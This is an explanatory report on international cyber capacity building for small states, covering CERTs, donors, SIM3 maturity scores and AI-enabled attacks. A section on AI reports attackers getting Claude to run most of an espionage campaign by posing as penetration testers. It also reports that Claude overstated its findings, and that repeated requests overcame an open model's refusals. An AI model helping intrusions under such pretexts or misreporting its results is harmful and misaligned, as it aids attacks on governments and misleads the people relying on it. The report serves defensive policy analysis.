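# Preparing smaller states for AI-enabled cyber threats through international capacity building

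## What is cyber capacity building, and who provides it?

Cyber capacity building is the help that one state or organisation gives another in developing the laws, institutions, skills and tools to prevent and handle cyberattacks. Richer governments, the European Union and the development banks pay for most of it. The recipients are mostly low- and middle-income countries, where the help goes to ministries, police forces, courts and the small technical teams that respond to breaches of government networks. The six Western Balkan states (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia) receive such help from several donors at once, partly because all six are seeking EU membership. Attackers have begun to use AI models for part of their work, which matters most in countries that already had few defenders.

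The boundaries of cyber capacity building are unclear. Collett and Barmpaliou, who had run such programmes for Britain and the European Commission, surveyed the field for the Commission in *International Cyber Capacity Building* (2021). They count only cross-border projects whose main purpose is to build cyber capabilities. This excludes services a country buys from a foreign company at full price, classified cooperation between intelligence agencies, and e-government projects that include some security work. Totals based on this definition can therefore miss a lot of security work, such as work funded by a loan to digitise a tax office.

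### The usual components

Between 2012 and 2018, Britain, the United States, the EU and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE, a body through which donors and recipients coordinate) each drew up a list of the cyber capacities a country needs. The lists cover much the same capacities but group them differently.

Strategy and law are on all of them. Foreign advisers help governments write national cybersecurity strategies and the legislation to go with them. Collett and Barmpaliou heard complaints of a "cookie cutter" approach, in which template strategies were reused across countries with little adaptation. For countries seeking EU membership, the law to follow is NIS2, a 2022 EU directive that sets security duties for important organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and public administration. Those organisations must warn the authorities of a significant incident within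 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours.

Work with police, prosecutors and judges is the oldest part of the field. It began when foreign trainers already teaching criminal justice courses were asked to add computer crime and digital evidence. Much of it now aims to bring countries into the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, whose members criminalise similar acts and help one another obtain electronic evidence. Work on skills and public awareness, from university courses to campaigns about suspicious emails, came later.

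Diplomacy is the newest area of cyber capacity building. Donors train officials to take part in United Nations talks on how international law applies to cyberattacks. *EU-AU cyber cooperation* (Arteaga, 2024) lists diplomacy as one of five pillars of the EU's scheme. Few trainers work in this area, and in 2021 most funders relied on a single organisation to teach the international law of cyberspace.

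The remaining component, and the one that takes up most of the equipment, is incident response.

### What a national CERT and a SOC do

A national CERT, or computer emergency response team, receives incident reports from across a country and coordinates the response. Many countries call it a CSIRT or CIRT instead. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, acknowledges that no definition is universally agreed. *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (2021), a guide from the Dutch research organisation TNO, defines a team as national if the state has formally given it that role, even if it sits outside government. The model dates back to the Internet Worm of 1988, a program that spread by itself between computers. FIRST, a worldwide association to coordinate the new teams' work, followed two years later.

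Most days at a CERT are routine. Staff read notices of new vulnerabilities (flaws in software), work out which ones affect systems in their country, and tell ministries, banks and power companies to install the updates, called patches, that fix them. They also answer reports from the public and trade information with foreign CERTs. DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, published a handbook for new recruits, *Introduction to Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (2023). It also has chapters on penetration testing, in which staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission, and on threat hunting, the search for intruders who have not set off an alarm.

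A security operations centre (SOC) monitors particular networks around the clock. Its software collects records of activity from the computers on those networks and raises alerts. Analysts work in shifts to decide which alerts matter, and most do not. A SOC can see only the networks that send it data, whereas a CERT can advise a hospital without ever having had access to its network.

Suppose an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC) notices an administrator's account copying a ministry's files to an unfamiliar address abroad. The analyst disconnects the machine from the network and calls the national computer emergency response team (CERT). CERT staff copy the records and any malicious program before someone wipes them, work out how the intruder got in, and look for the same traces in other ministries. They warn others who are exposed, ask foreign CERTs or the software's maker for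 help, and pass evidence to the police. Closing the way in and restoring systems from backups takes longer. Without a SOC, the ministry may not notice the intrusion until its files no longer open. National law determines whether the CERT can order a ministry to disconnect a server or can only ask, so a donor that pays only for technical training may find that the people it trained lack the authority to act.

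### Why small states are a distinct case

Keeping one analyst on duty at all times in a security operations centre (SOC) takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour contracts. Holidays, illness and training raise that to five or six people in practice. Germany and Montenegro need the same number, which is a negligible part of a large state's budget but may be a small state's whole team.

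Trained people are also scarce. Arteaga cites a World Economic Forum estimate of around 20,000 certified security professionals in Africa, a continent of 1.4 billion. That is one for every 70,000 inhabitants, and at that rate a state of 600,000 would have eight or nine. Many capable people hold no certificate, and the ratio is surely better in Europe, but numbers this small explain why the same few people attend every donor's workshop. Banks and foreign software firms hiring remotely can usually outbid the civil service for them, and every course a donor pays for raises the salary the trainee can command. In *Global Cybercrime* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, officials and international experts named the difficulty of keeping highly trained staff as one of six shared obstacles to building capacity against cybercrime.

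Small governments also tend to buy from a few IT firms and run many ministries on one network or through one contractor, so an intruder who gets into the contractor's systems may reach them all. A large federal state could lose one ministry's network and still collect customs duties. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them, paralysed the government of Vanuatu. The European Commission's *EU CyberNet II* page cites the attack as a reason for helping Pacific states. Costa Rica, with about five million people, suffered a year of repeated ransomware attacks on government networks. According to GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy*, they disrupted health care, tax collection and customs and led to a national emergency.

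Small states have the advantage of fewer networks to watch, and the head of the CERT may be able to call every bank's security manager directly. GFCE's *National Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* advises countries that cannot fund an effective team of their own to consider subcontracting the function to a suitable party. This would ease the staffing problem but make the country heavily dependent on one more supplier.

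### Who pays, and who does the work

Nobody has a reliable total for global spending on cyber capacity building. When the researcher Robert Morgus asked experts to estimate it in 2018, most answered between $100 million and $300 million, with outliers at $50 million and $1 billion. Collett and Barmpaliou, who report his result, found projects easier to count. The Cybil Portal, a public database, listed more than 250 active projects in 2019, though some important donors had entered nothing.

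The United States has been among the largest funders. Its State Department set up a cybercrime programme in 2004 and a cybersecurity capacity programme in 2014. GAO lists an agreement under which the State Department pays the Department of Defense an estimated $50 million over ten years to help other governments protect civilian networks. It also lists $37 million for Ukraine and $25 million for Costa Rica, both announced in 2023. In 2025, the Trump administration ended more than $175 million of cybersecurity programmes at USAID, the US development agency, according to The Cipher Brief's *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners*.

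The EU spreads its funding over many medium-sized projects. The European Commission's *The EU is supporting capacity building against cybercrime* (2025) gives a combined budget of €78 million for twelve active projects, an average of €6.5 million each. Britain began funding projects abroad in 2012, and its annual spending rose about fivefold in the few years after 2017.

Barmpaliou and Pawlak (2025), in *Between Ambition and Pragmatism*, note that donor governments rely mainly on grants and technical advice, which are hard to scale up, whereas development banks can also lend. The World Bank does both, and since 2021 it has run a cybersecurity trust fund with money from Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has helped countries set up CERTs since 2010 and publishes an index that ranks their readiness.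 The GFCE, which the Dutch government took the lead in founding in 2015, is chiefly a place to exchange information and match requests for help with offers. It depends on voluntary contributions from its members, which limits what it can do about overlapping projects.

Donor ministries seldom deliver the work themselves. They fund an implementer, which may be a state agency, an international organisation, a company or a non-profit, to help the recipient CERT. Germany uses its development agency, GIZ. Estonia's Information System Authority runs EU CyberNet, a pool of more than 500 experts whom the EU can send abroad. Another Estonian body, the e-Governance Academy, is a non-profit foundation that carries out EU-funded projects in other countries and compiles its own index of national cybersecurity. Estonia's prominence makes sense because it built its digital state recently and with few people.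 Elsewhere the supply of implementers is less consistent, and programme managers told Collett and Barmpaliou that some winning bidders lacked the experience for the more technical projects.

Cyber capacity building is unevenly distributed, and being small and exposed is evidently not enough to attract a donor. In the Cybil data, Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria, Botswana and Rwanda together took part in a quarter of the projects involving African Union members, the same share as the 28 members with the fewest projects combined.

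### From the first projects to the Accra Call

The earliest projects date from the late 1990s, but the field took its present shape in the 2010s. The EU set aside dedicated money in 2013. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN encouraged states to establish a national CERT or designate an organisation to fill the role, according to *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (2015), from the Berlin policy institute GPPi. Security officials, diplomats and police ran most of the early work, with little contact with the much larger field of development aid. Ghana hosted a conference in Accra in November 2023 to close that gap. The conference produced the *Accra Call for Cyber Resilient Development*, which lists sixteen voluntary actions, including building security into ordinary development projects, fitting help to each country's capacity to absorb it, and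 measuring results better. The Call describes demand for help as "far outstripping the current supply". Nearly 50 governments and organisations endorsed it early on, according to the World Bank's *Global Conference on Cyber Capacity Building* (2024), but endorsement did not oblige them to spend anything. A second conference, in Geneva in 2025, assessed progress, according to the Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation.

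### A project from start to finish

A typical project to strengthen a national CERT lasts a few years and begins with an assessment. Outside experts interview officials, regulators and companies, then score the country against a maturity model, which rates how developed its defences are. Somalia, one of the poorer recipients, started a World Bank project after its officials attended a GFCE meeting. The project was for the country's first national cybersecurity strategy and its incident response, with an assessment by an Oxford University centre and a southern African partner to guide the work.

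The donor then sets out what the project should achieve and how success will be judged, and chooses an implementer, often by competitive tender. The implementer hires trainers and agrees a work plan with the recipient. A well-run project also includes a baseline study, which records conditions at the start.

Training usually takes the most time. Staff learn to analyse malicious programs or preserve evidence, and take a test before and after. Donors traditionally flew in an adviser for a week, but they have been moving towards local hires and advisers who stay for months, because a CERT's questions tend to arise after a visitor has left. Projects also supply equipment such as servers, monitoring software and sometimes a whole SOC, which is what much of the Costa Rican package was for. Hardware and licences keep costing money after the project closes.

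The next step is an exercise. In a table-top version, officials talk through an invented attack in one room while the organisers report new setbacks. This costs little and is often embarrassing, and it exposes problems that training does not, such as two agencies each believing that the other will tell the press. In a technical version, the CERT defends a simulated network under attack.

At the end of a project, the implementer repeats the baseline study and sends the donor a closing report, which outsiders rarely see. Collett and Barmpaliou found very few published evaluations, though they knew from their own careers that more existed.

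### Output, outcome and impact

Good closing reports separate three kinds of result. An output is what the programme produced, such as thirty trained analysts or a draft law. An outcome is what the recipients then did differently. For example, the analysts now handle incidents they used to miss, or parliament passed the law and a regulator enforces it. Impact is the harm these changes prevented.

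The European Commission's *Results and Indicators for Development* (2021), a guide for staff who design EU projects, provides indicators for measuring this chain. For a CERT, the outputs include the number of employees trained and incidents handled with the project's support. One outcome indicator is whether the national budget has a line for the CERT. This is a good choice because a government that pays the salaries itself probably means to keep the team. For impact, the guide suggests country scores, including the ITU's index and Freedom House's rating of internet freedom. These are weak measures of harm avoided, because a country's score can rise when it passes a law and none of the scores measure how many attacks failed.

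The guide lists the number of victims under outcomes, but this figure can also be misleading. A new CERT gives people somewhere to report, so recorded incidents may rise while defences improve.

Outputs are much easier to count than outcomes or impact, and donors publish them most. The European Commission's *EU CyberNet enters second phase to strengthen global cyber resilience* (2025) reports 252 activities and more than 13,000 participants in the network's first six years. Outcomes take longer to appear and are harder to attribute. An EU project advised Malaysia's national agency through the legislative process for the Cyber Security Act, adopted in 2024, but Malaysia might well have passed a similar law anyway. Impact is harder still to measure, because it requires comparison with the attacks that would have succeeded without the help, which nobody observes.

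## What has AI changed for the attackers that small states face?

AI has made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and people with less skill can now carry them out. Intruders still depend on stolen passwords, unpatched software and employees who trust the wrong email, but they now give much of the work to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools on their own to carry out tasks with many steps. Small states will probably first notice an increase in the number of attacks. A group that once had time to study ten targets can now study a hundred, so it is more likely to include a ministry in a country of two million people.

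Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, because an AI company can see what attackers ask its models to do. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of break-ins. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a wider sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and scores how dangerous the AI's help was. The most recent source, *Detecting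 and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), collects case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Anthropic sees only the misuse that it catches on its own models. Its records do not include attacks that use a competitor's model or a downloaded model run on a private computer. Guru and colleagues kept only the accounts with enough detail to classify, and Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were the "most notable and novel" it had found. The three sources are therefore much better evidence of what attackers can do with AI than of how often they do it.

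### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder first has to learn which of a target's computers face the internet and what software they run. In the 2025 campaign, the operators specified a target and Claude catalogued its systems, working on several targets at once. In the 2026 cases, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates did this work continuously. Its AI agents searched for exposed systems, compared them with known vulnerabilities and saved the results, which they used to widen the next search. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, including several government agencies.

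Searches like this can pick up a government simply because it runs a vulnerable device. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the payoff about the same, which makes "previously marginal targets viable". Many ministries in small states were marginal targets. They also lose the unplanned protection of running obscure systems. A foreign intruder used to have to work out, for example, the custom system that a local contractor had built for the land registry, but Anthropic found that AI makes such systems easy to understand.

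The next stage is deceiving staff. A convincing email in Albanian or Macedonian once required someone who wrote the language well, but a model can now draft one in seconds. AI also automated other parts of the work in an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. It registered web addresses, set up the servers behind them, sent the emails and watched for victims who responded, while the human operator mostly adjusted the instructions. The operation stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a regional intergovernmental body.

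Email deception is nevertheless a smaller part of the problem than its reputation suggests. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Fraudulent emails began 6% of the intrusions and fraudulent phone calls 11%. Kutscher attributes the move to phone calls to better email filtering. Guru and colleagues also saw phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up access) decline by 8.6% among their banned accounts between the first and second halves of the year.

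Attackers used exploits, which are methods of breaking in through a vulnerability, to start 32% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data, more than any other route. In one sequence from the 2025 campaign, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit for it and using it to get in. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. The Chinese-speaking group in the 2026 cases also looked for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not know about or has not patched. Its agents worked through the software of security and network appliances, tested ideas on copies in a laboratory and kept what worked. One such effort produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group tried its exploits on appliances that several governments owned.

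Of the 832 attacker accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, only 54 (6.5%) used AI to move from the first computer they broke into towards more important ones, whereas 560 (67%) used it to write malicious software. Those 54 were also the most worrying, with an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100 against 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also combines an attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, so it does not measure damage done. Still, the 2026 cases fit the trend. In one, a criminal went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A national CERT that works only office hours could miss such an attack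 entirely.

The last stage is theft or destruction. In the 2025 campaign, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database, sort the contents by their value to an intelligence service and write a summary. The operator then took five to twenty minutes to check the result. Reading stolen files used to be a bottleneck, particularly when they were in a language that few foreign analysts know, but a model removes most of that work.

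Two of the 2026 cases involved governments outside the usual list of major targets. The Russian operation used stolen remote-access credentials to break into a North African government technology authority and took over the server that managed the authority's accounts. It copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. The Chinese-speaking group took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian agency. Anthropic does not name either country, so it is unclear whether either is a small state. It mentions no Western Balkan government, though it identifies many European targets only by type.

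There is less evidence of AI use in destructive attacks. Actions that damage or disrupt systems made up 2.8% of those Guru and colleagues recorded. One French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would let the activist back in. Attackers can also destroy systems without AI, as Iranian hackers did when they wiped Albanian government systems in 2022.

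Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work across the whole 2025 campaign, based on the volume and speed of requests, which peaked at several per second. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords or copying data out. They got Claude to take part by posing as employees of security firms testing a client's defences. Claude also slowed the operators down by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so they had to check its results. By 2026 at least one criminal had automated that checking, using agents that tested each finding for working access before adding it to a report.

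### What Mythos Preview could do

The attackers in these cases used generally available models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) described a stronger one. Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, and Anthropic at first made it available only to selected companies and open-source developers.

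Researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked an AI model, Mythos Preview, to find a security vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and another copy checked which findings were real and important. The model found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. That vulnerability and several dozen other findings came from a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Professional reviewers read 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

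Mythos Preview was also far better than its predecessor at turning vulnerabilities into exploits. Given a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, it produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the browser's protective layers. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

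For small states, Mythos Preview's ability to exploit vulnerabilities that already have patches matters more than the zero-days. Carlini and colleagues gave the model the public reference number of a patched vulnerability and the code change that fixed it. From these it built a working exploit without help, in one case in under a day and for less than $2,000. The same job used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Attackers can therefore use any published patch as a starting point for attacks on those who have not yet installed it.

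Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The simulation starts with the attacker already inside, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended" systems on its own, but could not say how it would do against strong defences. A municipal network with no security operations centre is probably closer to the simulation than to a well-run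 bank's network.

AISI's May follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had done. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend.

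Some readers thought that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, cites sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it should not reassure small states, because it means that a second company reached the same level within weeks.

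Restrictions on the strongest models give defenders only limited time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared those models with ones that anyone can download and run privately. The best downloadable models performed like frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. They were also cheaper. One attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Repeating a request a few times was enough to overcome DeepSeek's occasional refusals. If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat such a large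 jump.

### How quickly attackers use a new vulnerability

Security companies disagree about how much time defenders have. Kutscher estimates that the average time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attackers began using a vulnerability, on average, a week before its maker released a patch. A few zero-days that attackers kept secret for months can greatly lower such an average. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a figure from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026.

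VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a calmer picture. It covers 495 vulnerabilities for which the company first found evidence of real attacks in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of them on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93% in 2025. For 304 of the 495, or 61%, the first evidence of an attack came more than a month after publication, and 55 had been public for over four years. The results probably differ from Rapid7's because VulnCheck includes old vulnerabilities that attackers have only recently begun to exploit. Neither company's figures isolate the effect of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

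Organisations patch more slowly than almost any of these figures allow. Moody's found that they take a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). By VulnCheck's figures, a ministry that installed every patch within a month would have fixed about three in five vulnerabilities before the first known attack. Routine patching is therefore worthwhile, but the other two in five need another defence, such as taking the system off the open internet.

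The governments with the best view of attackers have taken the faster estimates seriously. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They asked leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. The three-page statement offers no data, so its authority depends on who signed it. The signatories admit that their advice is ordinary good practice, which small governments were already struggling to follow.

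### How common AI-assisted attacks are

Nobody has a good count of the cybercrimes that involve AI. The figure most relevant to the recipients of cyber capacity building comes from INTERPOL (2026), which announced in August 2026 that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The underlying report, INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), gives weaker evidence than the announcement implies. INTERPOL surveyed 49 African countries and 36 replied. The 55% combines two answers to a question about how often cybercrime cases involved AI, 47% for "occasionally" and 8% for "frequently". That looks like a share of respondents (about 20 countries, if each gave one answer), not a share of crimes. INTERPOL also doesn't define involvement where it gives the figure, so an investigator could have counted a case in which a fraudster polished an email with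 a chatbot.

The African police may well be right that AI is common in fraud. In Uganda, a fake video of a well-known figure promoted an investment scheme that cost victims more than $2 million. The evidence is weaker for break-ins. INTERPOL describes a program called PromptLock as an emerging strain of AI-driven ransomware, but a few pages later explains that it is an academic concept that criminals have not yet used. Kutscher, drawing on Mandiant's investigations, did not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and attributed the great majority to human and organisational failures. Both sources may understate AI's current role in break-ins, since most of Anthropic's 2026 cases are more recent.

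### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Defenders can use the same models, and there is good reason to expect them to benefit more eventually. Carlini and colleagues compare AI with fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program random input until it crashes. Fuzzing became a standard way for software makers to find their own mistakes, although security experts had once feared it would mainly help attackers. Software makers can also use AI to check new code before attackers can see it. AISI spent two weeks checking its own systems with AI and found several real problems, including an error in its cloud set-up that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

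So far, attackers are known to have exploited few of the vulnerabilities that AI has found. VulnCheck counted 1,061 published vulnerabilities that researchers had discovered with AI tools, and found evidence of real attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing widely used software with Mythos Preview, had reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published vulnerabilities and one had a confirmed attack. These counts miss attacks that nobody noticed, and most of the Glasswing findings were not yet public. Even so, they are some evidence that defenders found these vulnerabilities before attackers did.

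Small states are at risk in the period between the discovery of a vulnerability and the installation of its patch. When a software maker releases a patch, customers who install it at once become safer, but those who wait three months are in more danger than before, because the patch shows attackers where the vulnerability is and an AI model can now cheaply work out how to exploit it. As AI finds more vulnerabilities and more patches are released, the gap between fast and slow organisations widens. Over the next few years, slow organisations could end up worse off even if software as a whole becomes much safer.

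Old software makes this worse, because makers do not release patches for products they have abandoned. In 2025 the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems, identified more than 6,000 exploitable vulnerabilities across Africa. INTERPOL, which reports the figure, says the vulnerabilities were well documented and easy to exploit, and that attackers most often targeted outdated routers, remote-access systems and misconfigured document platforms. Namibia's national telecommunications provider lost 500,000 personal and financial records through an administrative page it had left open to the internet, so the attackers did not need a zero-day.

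Small governments often patch slowly because of contracts and fear of breaking systems, more than ignorance. If one IT firm maintains a dozen ministries, an update waits for that firm's next visit. An official who knows that the payroll system broke after the last update also has good reason to put off the next one. Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates wherever possible. These need few staff, but someone senior has to accept that they will occasionally cause a system to fail.

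A shortage of staff also limits the use of AI for defence. A model can produce a hundred plausible warnings overnight, but people must still decide which to act on and persuade a ministry to take a server offline. In INTERPOL's survey, 92% of police agencies named a lack of technical expertise as the main obstacle to adopting AI tools, and many countries had cybercrime units of fewer than ten people. National CERTs may be better placed than the police, but they hire from the same small pool of candidates.

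Attackers can also use AI to weaken the cheapest defences. The Russian operation used agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software, and to alter and rebuild the software until they did not. Small CERTs rely heavily on lists of known malicious files that larger partners share with them, and those lists now go out of date faster. Watching for unusual behaviour, such as an administrator's account copying files at three in the morning, stays effective for longer, but it requires staff who know what is normal on their network and records that go back far enough to check. Kutscher reports that some intruders stay for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their records for 90 days.

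## How is a country's cyber readiness measured, and do the scores mean anything?

A donor that wants a CERT to cope with intruders who finish an attack in three hours first has to know what the team can do now. The usual way to find out is a maturity assessment. Two of the main instruments score individual teams: SIM3, which CERT practitioners designed, and a set of steps that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, built on it. Three others, from Oxford University, the ITU and Estonia, score whole countries.

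All five measures mostly record whether laws, institutions and written procedures exist. That is worth knowing and fairly easy to check, but it is weak evidence of how well a country would defend itself against a real intruder.

### How SIM3 and ENISA score a CERT

SIM3 stands for Security Incident Management Maturity Model. S-CURE and PRESECURE's *SIM3 Reference Model* (2015) groups its measures, called parameters, into four areas: organisation, human, tools and processes. A 2019 presentation by the Open CSIRT Foundation, a non-profit, counts 44 parameters. Ten concern the organisation, such as whether the team has a mandate and a defined set of clients. Seven concern staff, including training and cover for absences. Ten concern tools, such as a system for tracking incidents, and seventeen concern processes, such as when to alert a minister or how to handle confidential information.

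Each parameter gets a level from 0 to 4. At level 0, the team has nothing in place or is unaware of the issue. At level 1, the staff know what to do but have never written it down. At level 2, there is a written version, and at level 3, the CERT's head has formally approved it. Level 4 requires a body above the CERT's management to check the matter regularly. The levels therefore measure whether a practice is documented and who approves or checks it, so a team can climb from 1 to 3 without changing what it does.

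A CERT can score itself on SIM3 or ask outsiders to do it. TF-CSIRT, a European association of CERTs, adopted the model in 2010 and uses it to certify teams. More than 100 European teams were using SIM3 by about 2020, according to Sekuloski in *DCAF's CSIRT Capacity Building Methodology*. The *SIM3 v2 interim standard* also mentions Brazil, Japan and Vietnam.

ENISA (2019) turned the model into three steps, basic, intermediate and advanced, with requirements for each parameter at every step. ENISA (2022) updated the framework but kept the three steps. According to Sekuloski, ENISA suggested that teams take one year to reach the basic step, two more for intermediate and another two for advanced. Each team first assesses itself, and then CERTs from other EU countries review the result. Setting a minimum for each parameter is stricter than taking an average, because good tools can't make up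 for a missing mandate. The peer review also introduces people who may later need to call each other during an incident.

### A worked example: ten people and no night shift

A hypothetical national CERT has ten staff: a head, a lawyer, an awareness officer and seven analysts. Everyone works from eight to four on weekdays. The government set the team up in a hurry, so the staff understand its organisation and staffing arrangements, but nobody has written them down (level 1). Someone keeps informal lists of the tools (level 2). Of the seventeen processes, the staff carry out twelve from memory and have never thought about the other five.

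A donor then pays for a year of legal and organisational advice. Parliament passes a law that defines the CERT's mandate, clients and authority, and a government committee reviews all three every year. A consultant helps the staff write a handbook covering everything else, and the head of the CERT signs it.

| Area of SIM3 | Parameters | Average level before | Average level after |
|---|---|---|---|
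| Organisation | 10 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Human | 7 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Tools | 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Processes | 17 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| All | 44 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The team has almost tripled its average without making a false claim. The handbook says that analysts review alerts every working morning, and an approved description of office-hours monitoring meets the wording of level 3 just as well as a description of a night shift would. SIM3 expects a CERT to state how fast it reacts, but the minimum for answering another CERT is a human reply within two working days.

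The office is still empty for 128 of the 168 hours in a week, or 76% of the time. Suppose an intruder starts at six on Friday evening and needs about three hours, as the criminal in Anthropic's cloud case did. The intruder would have control by nine, 59 hours before the first analyst arrived and saw the alert.

Staffing one seat around the clock would take five or six of the ten employees, so a night shift may be a poor use of them. It would take less staff time for analysts to take turns carrying a phone that software rings for the few alerts that can't wait. That might cut the delay from days to under an hour. This change would barely affect the SIM3 score, because the team already had a written, approved detection process.

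The law and the handbook are still useful. Without the law, a ministry could refuse to disconnect an infected server, and without the handbook, the team could lose half its knowledge if two people resigned. The example shows only that a donor can't tell from a rise in the score which of these problems the team has solved.

### How DCAF assessed five Balkan teams

Between 2016 and 2020, DCAF assessed five CERTs in the Western Balkans: those of Serbia's interior ministry and its government IT office, and the national CERTs of Serbia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Britain funded the main project, which ran from July 2018 to March 2021. DCAF cared less about the level a team reached than about whether it had started to improve in ways that others noticed. It looked for three signs: the CERT became more visible to the organisations it serves, became more visible abroad, or began to provide or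 improve a key service.

DCAF began by reading the relevant laws, working out who wanted the CERT to improve and winning the team's trust. Outside experts then interviewed the CERT's staff and clients and, where possible, ran a table-top exercise. The experts and the CERT agreed on a development plan, which the CERT's management had to endorse. Training and exchanges with other teams followed. Finally, DCAF checked whether clients and foreign CERTs had noticed that the team was more active, and whether international associations had admitted it or raised its status.

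Sekuloski describes the five cases without naming the teams. The best result came from a government CERT that DCAF helped build almost from scratch. DCAF's experts mapped each service's current level, the level the team wanted, and the level it could reach in 18 and 36 months. They also separated staffing needs from equipment needs, and suggested free open-source tools where money for software was short. The team revised the plan itself as circumstances changed, and over several years it became one of the most capable in the region.

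Another case resembles the worked example but turned out better. A newly formed national CERT had a clear legal mandate but was struggling to offer any services. DCAF's experts helped it assess itself using ENISA's version of SIM3. There was no budget for a detailed training plan, so much of their advice was about writing down policies and practices. The documents helped the CERT win accreditation from TF-CSIRT and membership of FIRST. Sekuloski reports that the recognition gave the staff confidence and that they became more active at home and abroad. DCAF also heard that they had taken part in several international responses. Paperwork can evidently lead to practical change when it brings a team into contact with others.

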